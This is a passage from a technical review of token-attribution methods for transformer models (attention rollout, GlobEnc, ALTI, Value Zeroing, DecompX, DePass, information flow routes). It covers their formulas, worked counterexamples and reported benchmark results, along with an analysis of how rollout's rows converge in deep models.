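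Modarressi and colleagues speculate that this cancellation occurs. It fits the numbers well, but they did not test it, for instance by resetting the outlier entries in the measurement. This possibility also affects how to read the context-mixing ratios, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured those lengths at the same intermediate point. Their average ratios changed little when they added the normalization, but the rankings of individual tokens could still be unreliable.

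### What agreement with saliency proves

A correlation of 0.77 with saliency is evidence of faithfulness only if saliency is itself faithful. The version in this experiment multiplies the gradient for the true class by the input embedding, entry by entry, and takes the length of the result:

saliency_j = ‖(∂y_c/∂e_j) ⊙ e_j‖

where y_c is the score of the true class and e_j is the embedding of token j. This saliency concerns one class, whereas GlobEnc gives the same ranking whichever class one asks about.

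Arras and colleagues tested gradients against a known answer. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and counted how often a method placed the verb's subject among its two highest-ranked tokens:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input, summed with signs | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
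| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The saliency in the GlobEnc experiment lies between the two gradient methods because it multiplies the gradient by the input but takes the length of the result instead of a signed sum. Positive and negative entries therefore cannot cancel. In token-removal tests on BERT, this version scores about the same as the length of the gradient alone. It is thus a reasonable reference for the BERT models that Modarressi and colleagues studied, and their ablation provides some evidence about rollout in those models. On Llama 3.2, where the length of the gradient barely beats chance, a high correlation with it would mean very little.

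Even on BERT, a method's correlation with saliency cannot show which of the two is right about the tokens where they disagree. A method more faithful than saliency would not necessarily agree with it more closely. Determining which is right requires a test against the model's behaviour.

### ALTI: distance to the output instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ran such a test on their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). It uses the same split as Kobayashi and colleagues, up to the normalization after attention, but measures each term's distance from the layer's result instead of the term's length.

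One of their two reasons for distrusting length is that it ignores direction. An attention block's output vectors tend to point in similar directions, so the cosine between two randomly chosen ones can be close to 1. The terms that make up each vector vary much more in direction, especially in the early layers, where they point almost anywhere, so a measure of their contributions has to account for direction.

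The other reason is outlier dimensions, a few entries that are far larger than the rest in nearly every vector. Euclidean length squares each entry, so these few can determine the result. In a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 0.5, the large entry accounts for 80% of the squared length but only 17% of the L1 length, which is the sum of the absolute values.

ALTI therefore uses the L1 norm. With t_ij for the term from source j and y_i for the output of the attention block at position i, the distance is

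d_ij = ‖y_i − t_ij‖_1

and the contribution is

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖_1 − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖_1 − d_ik)

Since ‖y_i‖_1 is the distance between the output and the zero vector, a source gets a positive score only if its term is closer to the output than the zero vector is. Clipping sets all other scores to 0. The rows of this contribution matrix sum to 1, and ALTI multiplies the matrices across layers as rollout does, again without adding an identity matrix.

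The formula also changes the measured share of a position's own vector. For the position itself, y_i − t_ii is the sum of the context vectors (apart from biases), so its score depends on the length of that sum. Many small context vectors in unrelated directions can therefore no longer outweigh one large vector. In the earlier case of 57 short context vectors at right angles, the position's own share was 31% by individual lengths and 77% by the context-mixing ratio. ALTI's formula with Euclidean distance gives 94%.

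### Where distance misleads

Distance to the output has its own weakness when large contributions cancel. Suppose three sources contribute (3, 0), (−2.9, 0) and (0, 1). The output is (0.1, 1), with an L1 length of 1.1.

| Contribution | Share by length | L1 distance to the output | ALTI score | Change in the output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 43% | 3.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| (−2.9, 0) | 42% | 4.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
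| (0, 1) | 14% | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Ranking by vector length puts the third source last, while ALTI assigns it all of the contribution. ALTI's result makes sense as a description of the output, which is almost identical to the third vector. But removing only the first source would change the output to (−2.9, 1), and removing only the second would change it to (3, 1). Both changes are much larger than the one from removing the third source, yet ALTI gives the first two sources no credit.

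Which ranking is better depends on which sources one removes. If the first two are removed together, the output barely changes, to (0, 1). ALTI's ranking is right for that case and for identifying which source would suffice on its own, but wrong for identifying which single source the output depends on most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's projection onto the output gives the three sources 0.30, −0.29 and 0.99, so it also ranks the third highest but at least shows that the other two were active.

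Clipping can also discard a helpful contribution. If the sources are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), the output is (1, 0). The first vector points in the right direction but overshoots, so it is no closer to the output than the zero vector is. Both scores are then 0, and the formula divides by zero. This is unlikely with hundreds of dimensions and a large residual vector, but partial overshooting still lowers scores.

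### How ALTI performed

Ferrando and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on four datasets. Three contain reviews, with short sentences in SST-2 and longer texts in Yelp and IMDB. In the fourth, the task is to predict whether a masked verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural. The results for BERT are below, with comprehensiveness (higher is better) before the slash and sufficiency (lower is better) after it. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an uninformative input, here a row of mask tokens, to the real one.

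| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Length of gradient × input | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
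| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI has the best comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and rollout has the worst of the eight methods. ALTI also has the best sufficiency throughout, apart from a tie on Yelp with a second version of integrated gradients. Averaged over all the combinations, it improves on the version of integrated gradients in the table by 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. These numbers are not safely comparable with scores from other publications, because the printed formula sums over five removal levels (0, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens) but divides by six, so even a perfect comprehensiveness score would be only about 0.67. The paper also gives the Yelp comprehensiveness for BERT as 0.221 elsewhere, though ALTI would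 still lead with that value.

An ablation tests the two changes separately. Switching from Euclidean length to Euclidean distance raises BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.300 on SST-2 and from 0.148 to 0.286 on IMDB. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance adds little (0.317 and 0.308) and makes no real difference on the verb task. The L1 norm helps more in RoBERTa, where it raises the IMDB score from 0.203 to 0.266. Ignoring direction therefore seems to be the more serious of the two problems with length, at least in BERT.

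The length-based method that scores 0.134 here includes only the normalization after attention, which is why its correlation with saliency collapsed in GlobEnc's ablation. On SST-2 that correlation was almost as low as the original rollout's, but the method's comprehensiveness is nearly twice as high (0.134 against 0.074). GlobEnc, with both normalizations, does better in 10 of the 12 combinations, usually by a modest margin. So omitting the second normalization does some harm, but far less than the correlations suggested. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalization to ALTI, it made a negligible difference on SST-2 across ten BERT models. A measure based on distance apparently doesn't need the two scales to cancel.

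A method can also outperform saliency. GlobEnc agrees closely with gradient × input on SST-2, and their comprehensiveness scores are similar (0.174 and 0.199), while ALTI scores 0.317. If Ferrando and colleagues had judged ALTI by its correlation with saliency, any improvement over saliency would have counted against it.

Their last test, of robustness, used ten BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2 that differed only in their random initial weights. They compared each method's attributions for the same sentence between every pair of models, using rank correlation and the Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either). ALTI's attributions were more alike across models than those of the gradient methods on both measures.

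Ferrando and colleagues justify the test by implementation invariance, the principle that two models computing the same function should receive the same attributions. But models that make the same predictions on most sentences may still compute different functions and rely on different words. A method that ignored the model and always ranked the longest words first would pass the test perfectly. ALTI also fails the strict form of the principle, which gradients satisfy, because it depends on the vectors inside each layer, and two sets of attention weights can produce the same output from different contributions. The agreement between the ten models is useful to anyone who wants stable explanations, but the evidence for ALTI's faithfulness comes from the removal tests.

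## Feed-forward networks and the loss of direction between layers

GlobEnc follows only the residual connection around the feed-forward network, and ALTI stops before it. Both leave out the network itself, which holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT-2. A feed-forward network cannot bring in anything from other positions, but the vector it receives already contains parts from many tokens, and the network can lengthen some of these parts and shrink others. Rollout has a separate problem even if every layer's contribution matrix is exactly right, because it passes on one number for each pair of positions, whereas the model passes on a vector.

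### Splitting the output of a nonlinear function

Applying either linear map in a feed-forward network to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results, but this is not true of the activation function between them. Suppose a neuron (one entry of the vector between the two maps) receives 3 from one token and −4 from another, and its activation function is max(0, s). Applying the function to each input separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3, but applying it to their sum gives max(0, −1) = 0.

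Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this by applying integrated gradients to the activation function alone. Let u_j be the neuron's input from source token j, s the sum of these inputs, and g the activation function. They raise all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

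c_j = u_j ∫ g′(ts) dt, with t from 0 to 1

The gradient depends only on the sum, and g(0) = 0, so the integral is simply g(s)/s:

c_j = u_j · g(s)/s

Each source receives a share of the neuron's output, g(s), in proportion to its contribution to the input, s. This multiplies each contribution by g(s)/s. BERT's activation function, GELU, equals s times the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, so g(s)/s is that probability and lies between 0 and 1.

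If a neuron with activation function max(0, s) receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, its output is 2, and the tokens' attributions are 3 and −1. If it receives 3 and −4, both attributions are 0, although removing the second token would raise the output from 0 to 3. As with the split of a normalized sum, the terms describe one forward pass and cannot be used to predict how the output would change if a token were removed.

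### What feed-forward blocks change

Kobayashi and colleagues computed contribution matrices for 11 encoders of the BERT and RoBERTa families and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured a component's effect as 1 minus the rank correlation, over all cells, between the matrices before and after it. On Wikipedia texts, the feed-forward network changed the matrix by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, averaged over layers. The changes were largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

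They then looked at the 50 pairs of tokens that each layer's feed-forward network amplified most. Many were pieces of the same word, parts of a name or fixed expression, or the same word at two positions. One of the authors assigned these categories by hand, but random pairs and random neighbouring pairs had a different mix of categories. How often two tokens occur together explains little of the amplification, because the correlation between the two in BERT was only 0.06 to 0.14.

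Much of the change made by the feed-forward network disappears soon afterwards. In most layers, the vector on the residual connection is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output added to it. The next layer normalization then removes more of the effect (in GPT-2, this normalization belongs to the following layer). Feed-forward outputs have a few outlier entries, and the normalization's learned scale tends to be small at these entries. In the layers where the network had a relatively large effect, the correlation between output size and scale ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in the BERT models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest scale, about 8 of 768 in BERT-base, the network's average effect dropped to 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.02 in GPT-2.

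A contribution matrix that includes the feed-forward network should therefore include the residual connection and normalization that follow, or it will exaggerate the change. The cancellation also suggests that GlobEnc and ALTI lose little, on average, by leaving the network out. However, the matrix for a text of 58 tokens has 3,364 cells, and a large change in the one cell that determines the prediction would hardly affect a rank correlation over all of them. The network can also change the direction of a token's contribution without changing its length, and a matrix of lengths does not show this.

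### Two correct matrices and a wrong product

Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and each vector has two entries. After layer 1, the vector at B's position is (3, 1), of which (3, 0) came from A and (0, 1) from B. Measured by length, A's share is 75% and B's is 25%. The vector at C's position is still C's own, (0.5, 0).

In layer 2, C's position gives all its attention to B's position, and the head turns a vector (a, b) into (0, 2b). The head therefore adds (0, 2) to the residual vector (0.5, 0), so that 80% of the new vector's length comes from B's position and 20% from C's own. Multiplying the shares of the two layers gives A a score of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. But the head turns A's part, (3, 0), into (0, 0):

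| Token | What reaches C's position | Actual share | Product of the two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both matrices are correct for their own layer, and in this case ALTI's distances give the same shares as lengths do. The error comes from multiplying the matrices. Let x_j be the whole vector at position j, u_jk the part of x_j that came from token k, and M_ij the linear map that carries vectors from j to i in layer 2. The correct length of token k's contribution to position i is ‖Σ_j M_ij u_jk‖. Apart from row scaling, rollout computes Σ_j ‖M_ij x_j‖ ‖u_jk‖, in which M_ij acts only on the whole vector x_j and never separately on u_jk.

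The formula also adds contributions that should cancel. If a token's contribution reaches a position as (1, 0) by one route and as (−1, 0) by another, the two vectors sum to zero, but rollout counts both routes in full.

Neither error can occur in Abnar and Zuidema's simplified layer, because every map only multiplies a vector by a positive number. But a trained head in BERT-base compresses vectors with 768 entries into value vectors with 64, so it maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. Although the twelve heads of a layer can together cover all directions, a particular head may still discard most of what an earlier layer added.

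### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoid having to split the feed-forward network by running it again. Their method is Value Zeroing, which the study of French speech recognition also used. It recomputes a layer's output at position i with token j's value vectors set to zero in all heads, and scores the change by cosine distance:

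C_ij = 1 − cos(output at i without j's values, original output at i)

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. The rest of the layer's computation is affected by the change, including the standard deviations and the outputs of the activation functions. Mohebbi and colleagues chose this over deleting token j's vector from the layer's input because deletion would also redistribute the attention. The full matrix requires one new run of the layer for each token, so an input of n tokens requires roughly as much computation as n additional forward passes.

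Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection untouched. C_ii covers only what a position takes from itself through attention, so the scores do not provide a residual weight for rollout. Mohebbi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the residual vector dominates the context-mixing ratio, even though earlier layers have already mixed context into that vector. This is a fair point about a single layer, but rollout already accounts for the earlier mixing when it multiplies by the lower layers' matrices, and that multiplication requires the residual vector's actual size.

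Cosine distance also grows roughly with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the output by 20 degrees scores about four times as high as one that turns it by 10 degrees (0.060 against 0.015). Once the rows are scaled to sum to 1, the strongest sources get more than a proportional share.

Mohebbi and colleagues ran their tests on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts, using sentences in which one cue word determines the masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the correct word in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after. Raw attention identified the cue words less well than random scores did. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other measures of context mixing did.

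They also trained classifiers to tell singular from plural using the masked position's vector in each layer. The classifiers tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave more weight to the cue word, with a correlation of 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after. For vector lengths, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.56. Each correlation is calculated over BERT's few layers, so the difference is not strong evidence in favor of Value Zeroing.

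The results after rollout are less impressive. The table shows rank correlations with blank-out:

| Scores combined by rollout | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation of all the methods tested, including the gradient methods, but 0.31 is still low for a task where one word settles the answer. In *DecompX* (2023), Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, who also developed GlobEnc, tested the rolled-out version on RoBERTa models fine-tuned for SST-2 and MNLI. It performed poorly when they masked the highest-ranked tokens. They suspect that the earlier blank-out test was too lenient. Blanking one word at a time misses interactions, since in "The movie was great and amusing" either adjective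 can be removed without changing the sentiment.

That objection is weaker for BLiMP, where a single word determines the answer, and they acknowledge that a difference between prompts and fine-tuned classifiers may have contributed. Their other criticism, that the method relies on rollout, is more important. Value Zeroing reduces each pair of positions to one number, however well it measures a single layer, so in the example with A, B and C the product would still credit A.

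### DecompX: one vector per token

DecompX does away with the matrices. For each position i, it keeps n vectors x_(i←k), one for each input token k, which always add up to the model's own vector at i. At the input, x_(i←i) is the token's embedding and all the others are zero. The attention step then becomes

z_(i←k) = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij f_h(x_(j←k))

Each head now acts on A's part and B's part separately, so in the example above, A's part correctly arrives as (0, 0). The method adds the residual parts x_(i←k), splits each normalization using the observed standard deviation, and multiplies every token's input to a neuron by g(s)/s. Modarressi and colleagues derive this factor as the slope of a straight line from the origin through the point (s, g(s)) on the activation function. Integrated gradients give the same factor, so the two methods differ here only in how they treat biases.

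Biases are constants in the model that don't come from any token. DecompX divides each bias b among the tokens in proportion to |b · z_k|, where z_k is token k's part of the vector to which the model adds b. It then passes the n vectors at CLS through the classifier in the same way. This gives each token one number per class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

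Modarressi and colleagues measured a form of comprehensiveness on BERT-base, averaged over several masking rates (higher is better). QNLI, which is new here, is a question-answering task. The last three rows remove one ingredient at a time from DecompX:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
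| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX leads by a wide margin on all four datasets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the gradient methods ranked tokens by the length of a vector, which is never negative. So none of the rival methods could rank a word that counts against the predicted class below a neutral one.

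Including the feed-forward network raises GlobEnc's scores by at most 0.035, but removing it from DecompX lowers its scores by 0.133 on SST-2 and 0.102 on MNLI. This would make sense if the network affects the direction of a token's contribution more than its length. The ablation does not prove this, because without the network's output the contributions no longer add up to the vector that the classifier receives.

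The row without the classifier is the most informative about rollout. This version carries vectors through all the layers but then ranks tokens by the length of their final vectors, so it is close to GlobEnc with feed-forward networks, except that it does not multiply scalars between layers. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that multiplying scalars loses information. Their results support this on three datasets, where the version with vectors gains 0.026 to 0.058, but on SST-2 it does worse (0.288 against 0.326). Most of DecompX's advantage appears only when the classifier is applied to the vectors. Without the classifier, taking lengths at the last step discards the direction that the method preserved through twelve layers.

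DecompX holds the attention weights, standard deviations and activation factors at their observed values, so it cannot credit a token for drawing a head's attention to another token. It also needs far more memory than rollout. For 512 tokens in BERT-base, the vectors of one layer contain about 201 million numbers, compared with 262,144 for a contribution matrix. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on GPT-2 or T5.

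There is a more efficient method if one only wants the scores for a single output. With all those quantities fixed, the network is a linear function of the token embeddings plus a constant. One backward pass through this fixed network gives a vector of coefficients for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the token's embedding is the DecompX score without biases. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related calculation for language models. It passes slopes backward through the model and multiplies them by the change in each token's embedding when a mask replaces the token. The additional memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

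### DePass: the same idea in decoders

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries one vector per token through decoders such as Llama 2, again with fixed attention weights. It also keeps each neuron's activation fixed, but divides the neuron's output among the tokens by a softmax. Token k's share of the output is exp(u_k) / Σ_m exp(u_m), where u_k is token k's input to the neuron.

This rule gives every token a positive share. With inputs of 3 and −1 and an output of 2, DecompX assigns 3 and −1, whereas DePass assigns 1.96 and 0.04, so the token that lowered the neuron's input gets a small positive share of its output. The effect can be much larger in long texts. Suppose one token supplies an input of 3 and 99 others supply nothing. Since exp(0) = 1, the first token gets only 17% of the output, and the rest goes to tokens that did not contribute. In a decoder, those tokens could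 include later ones, unless the code masks them.

Both rules for dividing a neuron's output produce parts that add up exactly to the model's vectors, which Hong and colleagues count as a guarantee of faithfulness, yet the two rules can give very different scores. In their tests on Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by rollout or gradient methods. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, all methods did about equally well, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. They did not include DecompX in this comparison, so it remains open which rule works better.

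Another DePass experiment uses the vectors in a way that rollout's scalars would not allow. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in hidden vectors, added false statements to factual prompts, and masked the 30% of tokens that contributed most to the untruthful direction. On one dataset, the false statements reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%, and masking raised it to 43.1%. An earlier method, which classifies each token by its own hidden vector, reached 25.7%. DePass did better than this method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

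### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction backward to build a small graph of the connections that mattered. The graph has a node for every position after each attention step and after each feed-forward network. The algorithm starts with the final vector at the position that predicts the next token. It uses ALTI's distance formula to score the vectors that sum to it, with a separate score for each head's contribution from each position. It keeps the vectors that score above a threshold (between 0.01 and 0.04 in their examples) and repeats the process from the nodes it has reached.

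The algorithm treats a feed-forward network's output as one vector and does not divide it among tokens. The route continues downward at the same position. This avoids the problem of the activation function but ignores any change the network made to the mixture of tokens.

The loss of direction remains because, at each node, the algorithm measures how close an incoming vector is to the whole vector there, regardless of which part a later layer used. In the example with A, B and C, it would go from C's position to B's with a score of 0.80 and from there to A with a score of 0.75. The graph would show a strong route from a token that contributed nothing. The route also does not depend on which word the model predicts, because the algorithm starts from the final vector and not from the score of a particular word.

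The method is fast because it treats attention weights as constants and needs only one forward pass. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces internal vectors with those from a contrasting prompt and needs a new forward pass for each replacement. Ferrando and Voita report that the method took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

Ferrando and Voita compared information flow routes with patching on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The routes ran largely through the attention heads that patching had identified. They also included several heads that were active in nearly every example, but subtracting the results for prompts with three different names removed these. This is good evidence that the method finds relevant heads, but it does not test scores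 for input tokens. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to study multilingual models, notes that information flow routes have the advantage of not requiring pairs of contrasting inputs but tend to yield larger circuits with more generic components.

In most layers of Llama 2 7B, the method showed that neither attention nor the feed-forward networks added anything noticeable at the first period of a text, and that later tokens treated this period like the marker at the beginning of the text. Rollout would still assign half of the vector to attention in each of these layers.

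Several methods from 2026 also follow routes through intermediate tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one, FlashTrace, and proposes another, VTRACE, for models that process images and text. FlashTrace scores a whole span of output. When some of the attribution falls on tokens that the model generated along the way, FlashTrace traces it further back for a limited number of steps. VTRACE adds up many paths between two positions in one computation, and uses extra forward passes only to set the balance between image and text. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) instead score each token by its single strongest path, using the same averaged attention and identity matrices as rollout.

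## What repeated multiplication does in deep and causal models

The original rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all multiply matrices whose rows sum to 1. Repeated multiplication tends to make the rows of the product more alike, however well each matrix describes its layer, so in a deep network every position can end up with nearly the same scores. In a decoder, the causal mask also shifts those scores toward the first token.

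### Why the rows become equal

Rollout computes R_l = Â_l R_(l−1), so each row of the new product is a weighted average of the rows of the old one. If "key" has scores of 10%, 30% and 50% at three positions, any weighted average of them lies between 10% and 50%. Each further layer averages again, which can narrow this range but never widen it. Once all the rows are equal, additional layers change nothing. The lower layers therefore determine the rollout of a very deep network, even though the upper layers are closer to the output.

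The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far this has gone. For a matrix P whose rows sum to 1, it is half the largest total difference between two rows:

κ(P) = ½ max_(i,k) Σ_j |P_ij − P_kj|

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when at least two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. In layer 1 of the three-token example, it is 0.4 for the raw attention matrix and 0.6 after that matrix is mixed with the identity.

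The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, κ(PQ) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q). To apply this to rollout, take a layer with residual weight ρ. Rows i and k of its matrix differ by ρ(e_i − e_k) + (1 − ρ)(a_i − a_k), where e_i is row i of the identity matrix and a_i is row i of the attention matrix A. Two different rows of the identity have no overlap at all, so the first part contributes ρ and the second at most (1 − ρ)κ(A):

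κ(ρI + (1 − ρ)A) ≤ ρ + (1 − ρ)κ(A)

For the whole network, κ(R_L) is at most the product of these terms over all the layers.

With even attention, κ(A) is 0 and each layer contributes a factor of exactly ρ. After 12 layers the coefficient is 0.5^12, or about 0.0002, under the original rule, and 0.8^12, or about 0.07, with a residual weight of 0.8. Under the original rule, rollout therefore gives positions 10 and 40 nearly the same scores for the input tokens. With a residual weight of 0.8, the scores of any two positions still differ by about 7% of the total.

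The bound does not always guarantee that the rows converge. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so without a mask κ(A) is always below 1, but it can be very close to 1. Suppose each position in a text of two paragraphs spreads 99% of its attention evenly over its own paragraph and 1% over the other. Then κ(A) is 0.98, a layer with ρ = 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.99, and the product of 12 such layers has a coefficient of 0.89. The rows quickly become similar within each paragraph but remain very different between paragraphs. Convergence is certain if the coefficients of all the attention matrices stay below some fixed number less than 1. If these coefficients or the residual weight approach 1 fast enough with depth, the bound levels off above zero.

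Rows can be equal without being uniform. The coefficient is 0 both for a matrix that gives every token the same score and for one that gives the entire score to a single token. It measures how much the scores still depend on the receiving position. To see whether the scores favour particular tokens, one has to look at the shared row.

### Twenty layers on blood measurements

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic and clinical measurements. Each of the 72 variables, such as glucose or albumin, is one token, and the models have no causal mask. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, using three random seeds per depth, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model accounts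 for. The third column, added here for comparison, gives the coefficient that perfectly even attention would produce.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | 0.5^L | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

At every depth they tested, the measured coefficient is between 1.3 and 1.9 times the value for even attention. Most of the decline therefore follows from the choice of 0.5 as the residual weight. With a weight of 0.8 and even attention, the 20-layer coefficient would be 0.012, about as high as the measured one at seven layers. Biccari and colleagues also prove that with a weight of 0.5 and 72 tokens, no single layer can have a coefficient below 0.49, whatever its attention looks like. (Averaging over people can lower the coefficient, so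 the matrices for individuals may be somewhat less uniform.)

The models predict about equally well at every depth, with a typical error of 7.5 to 7.6 years, while the differences between rollout's rows shrink by a factor of 100,000. The coefficient is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model works. The similar errors don't prove that the model's own vectors stay distinct, because these models average the vectors of all positions before they predict.

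Biccari and colleagues rank the variables by the common row that remains. They compared this row with an even distribution by adding up the absolute differences over all variables. The total was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.018 in randomly initialized ones, so the row is less even after training. The differences are modest, since a total of 0.15 means that a variable's score is on average 15% above or below an even share. For the random models, the total is the same to six decimal places at every depth from 11 to 20 layers, as one would expect if models with the same seed start with the same lower layers and the extra layers no longer affect the product.

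Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout ranking with one from GradientExplainer, which estimates each variable's effect on the prediction by averaging gradients over many reference inputs to approximate Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on depth, while two random lists of six would share only 8%. Over all 72 variables, however, the rank correlation was close to zero. Both results are possible because even perfect agreement on the first six, with a random order for the other 66, would give a correlation of only about 0.23. The rollout rankings from different seeds correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.80, so the order of the lower-ranked variables is fairly stable, but it has little relation to their estimated effect on the prediction.

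Biccari and colleagues also prove a link between the two kinds of score, under strong assumptions. If the variables are independent, the rollout matrix is the same for every input, and the model is close to a linear function of the rolled-out variables, then a variable's average Shapley value is at most a constant times its rollout score, plus an error term. This bound hardly distinguishes the variables when nearly all rollout scores are close together, and the paper states that it does not imply that the two scores rank variables in the same order. They decline to call rollout a faithful attribution or a causal explanation and use it only to describe how attention spreads scores between tokens. Their evidence comes from one group of patients and a synthetic dataset they generated with ChatGPT, and they did not test whether changing the highly ranked variables changes the prediction.

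### Rank collapse in attention without residual connections

Do the model's own vectors also become equal? Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that they can, and very quickly, in a network that consists only of attention layers. They split the matrix of vectors X into a part that is the same at every position and a remainder, res(X), that contains the differences. For one head per layer, the remainder after L layers satisfies

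‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ (4β/√d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the learned weights and d_qk is the length of the queries and keys. Constants aside, each layer cubes the remainder. A remainder of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two, whereas a product of fixed matrices would shrink it by a similar factor each time. When the remainder reaches zero, all positions hold the same vector and X has rank one, hence the name rank collapse.

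The cubic rate comes from feedback that rollout lacks. Attention weights depend on the vectors, so as the vectors become more alike, the rows of the attention matrix do too, and the next layer mixes the vectors even more thoroughly. Rollout takes its matrices from a working model, where this feedback has not led to full collapse, so its rows converge at the slower rate of ordinary matrix products. The bound also guarantees collapse only when the learned weights are small and the inputs are already fairly similar, though Dong and colleagues observed collapse much more widely.

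Dong and colleagues then put back the other parts of a transformer. Residual connections can prevent the collapse because one path always bypasses attention in every layer and keeps the original differences. Feed-forward networks slow it down, since a nonlinear function can increase the rank. They argue that layer normalization does not help, because for a given input it amounts to a linear map applied to every vector, which cannot raise the rank. On Wikipedia biographies, three trained models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet) collapsed rapidly once the residual connections were removed. They caution that this change also gives the feed-forward networks inputs that did not occur in training, so the test probably understates how much those networks help.

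Rollout includes the residual connection too, but its rows still converge because it rescales that connection. A real layer keeps the old vector at full length and adds the attention output to it, whereas rollout multiplies the old vector's share by 0.5 at every layer. An extreme case from Dong and colleagues' proof shows the difference. If all the value maps are zero, attention adds nothing and every position keeps its own vector through every layer. With attention spread evenly, the original rollout would still give every position nearly identical scores after 12 layers. GlobEnc and ALTI would get this case right because they include the residual vector at its true size.

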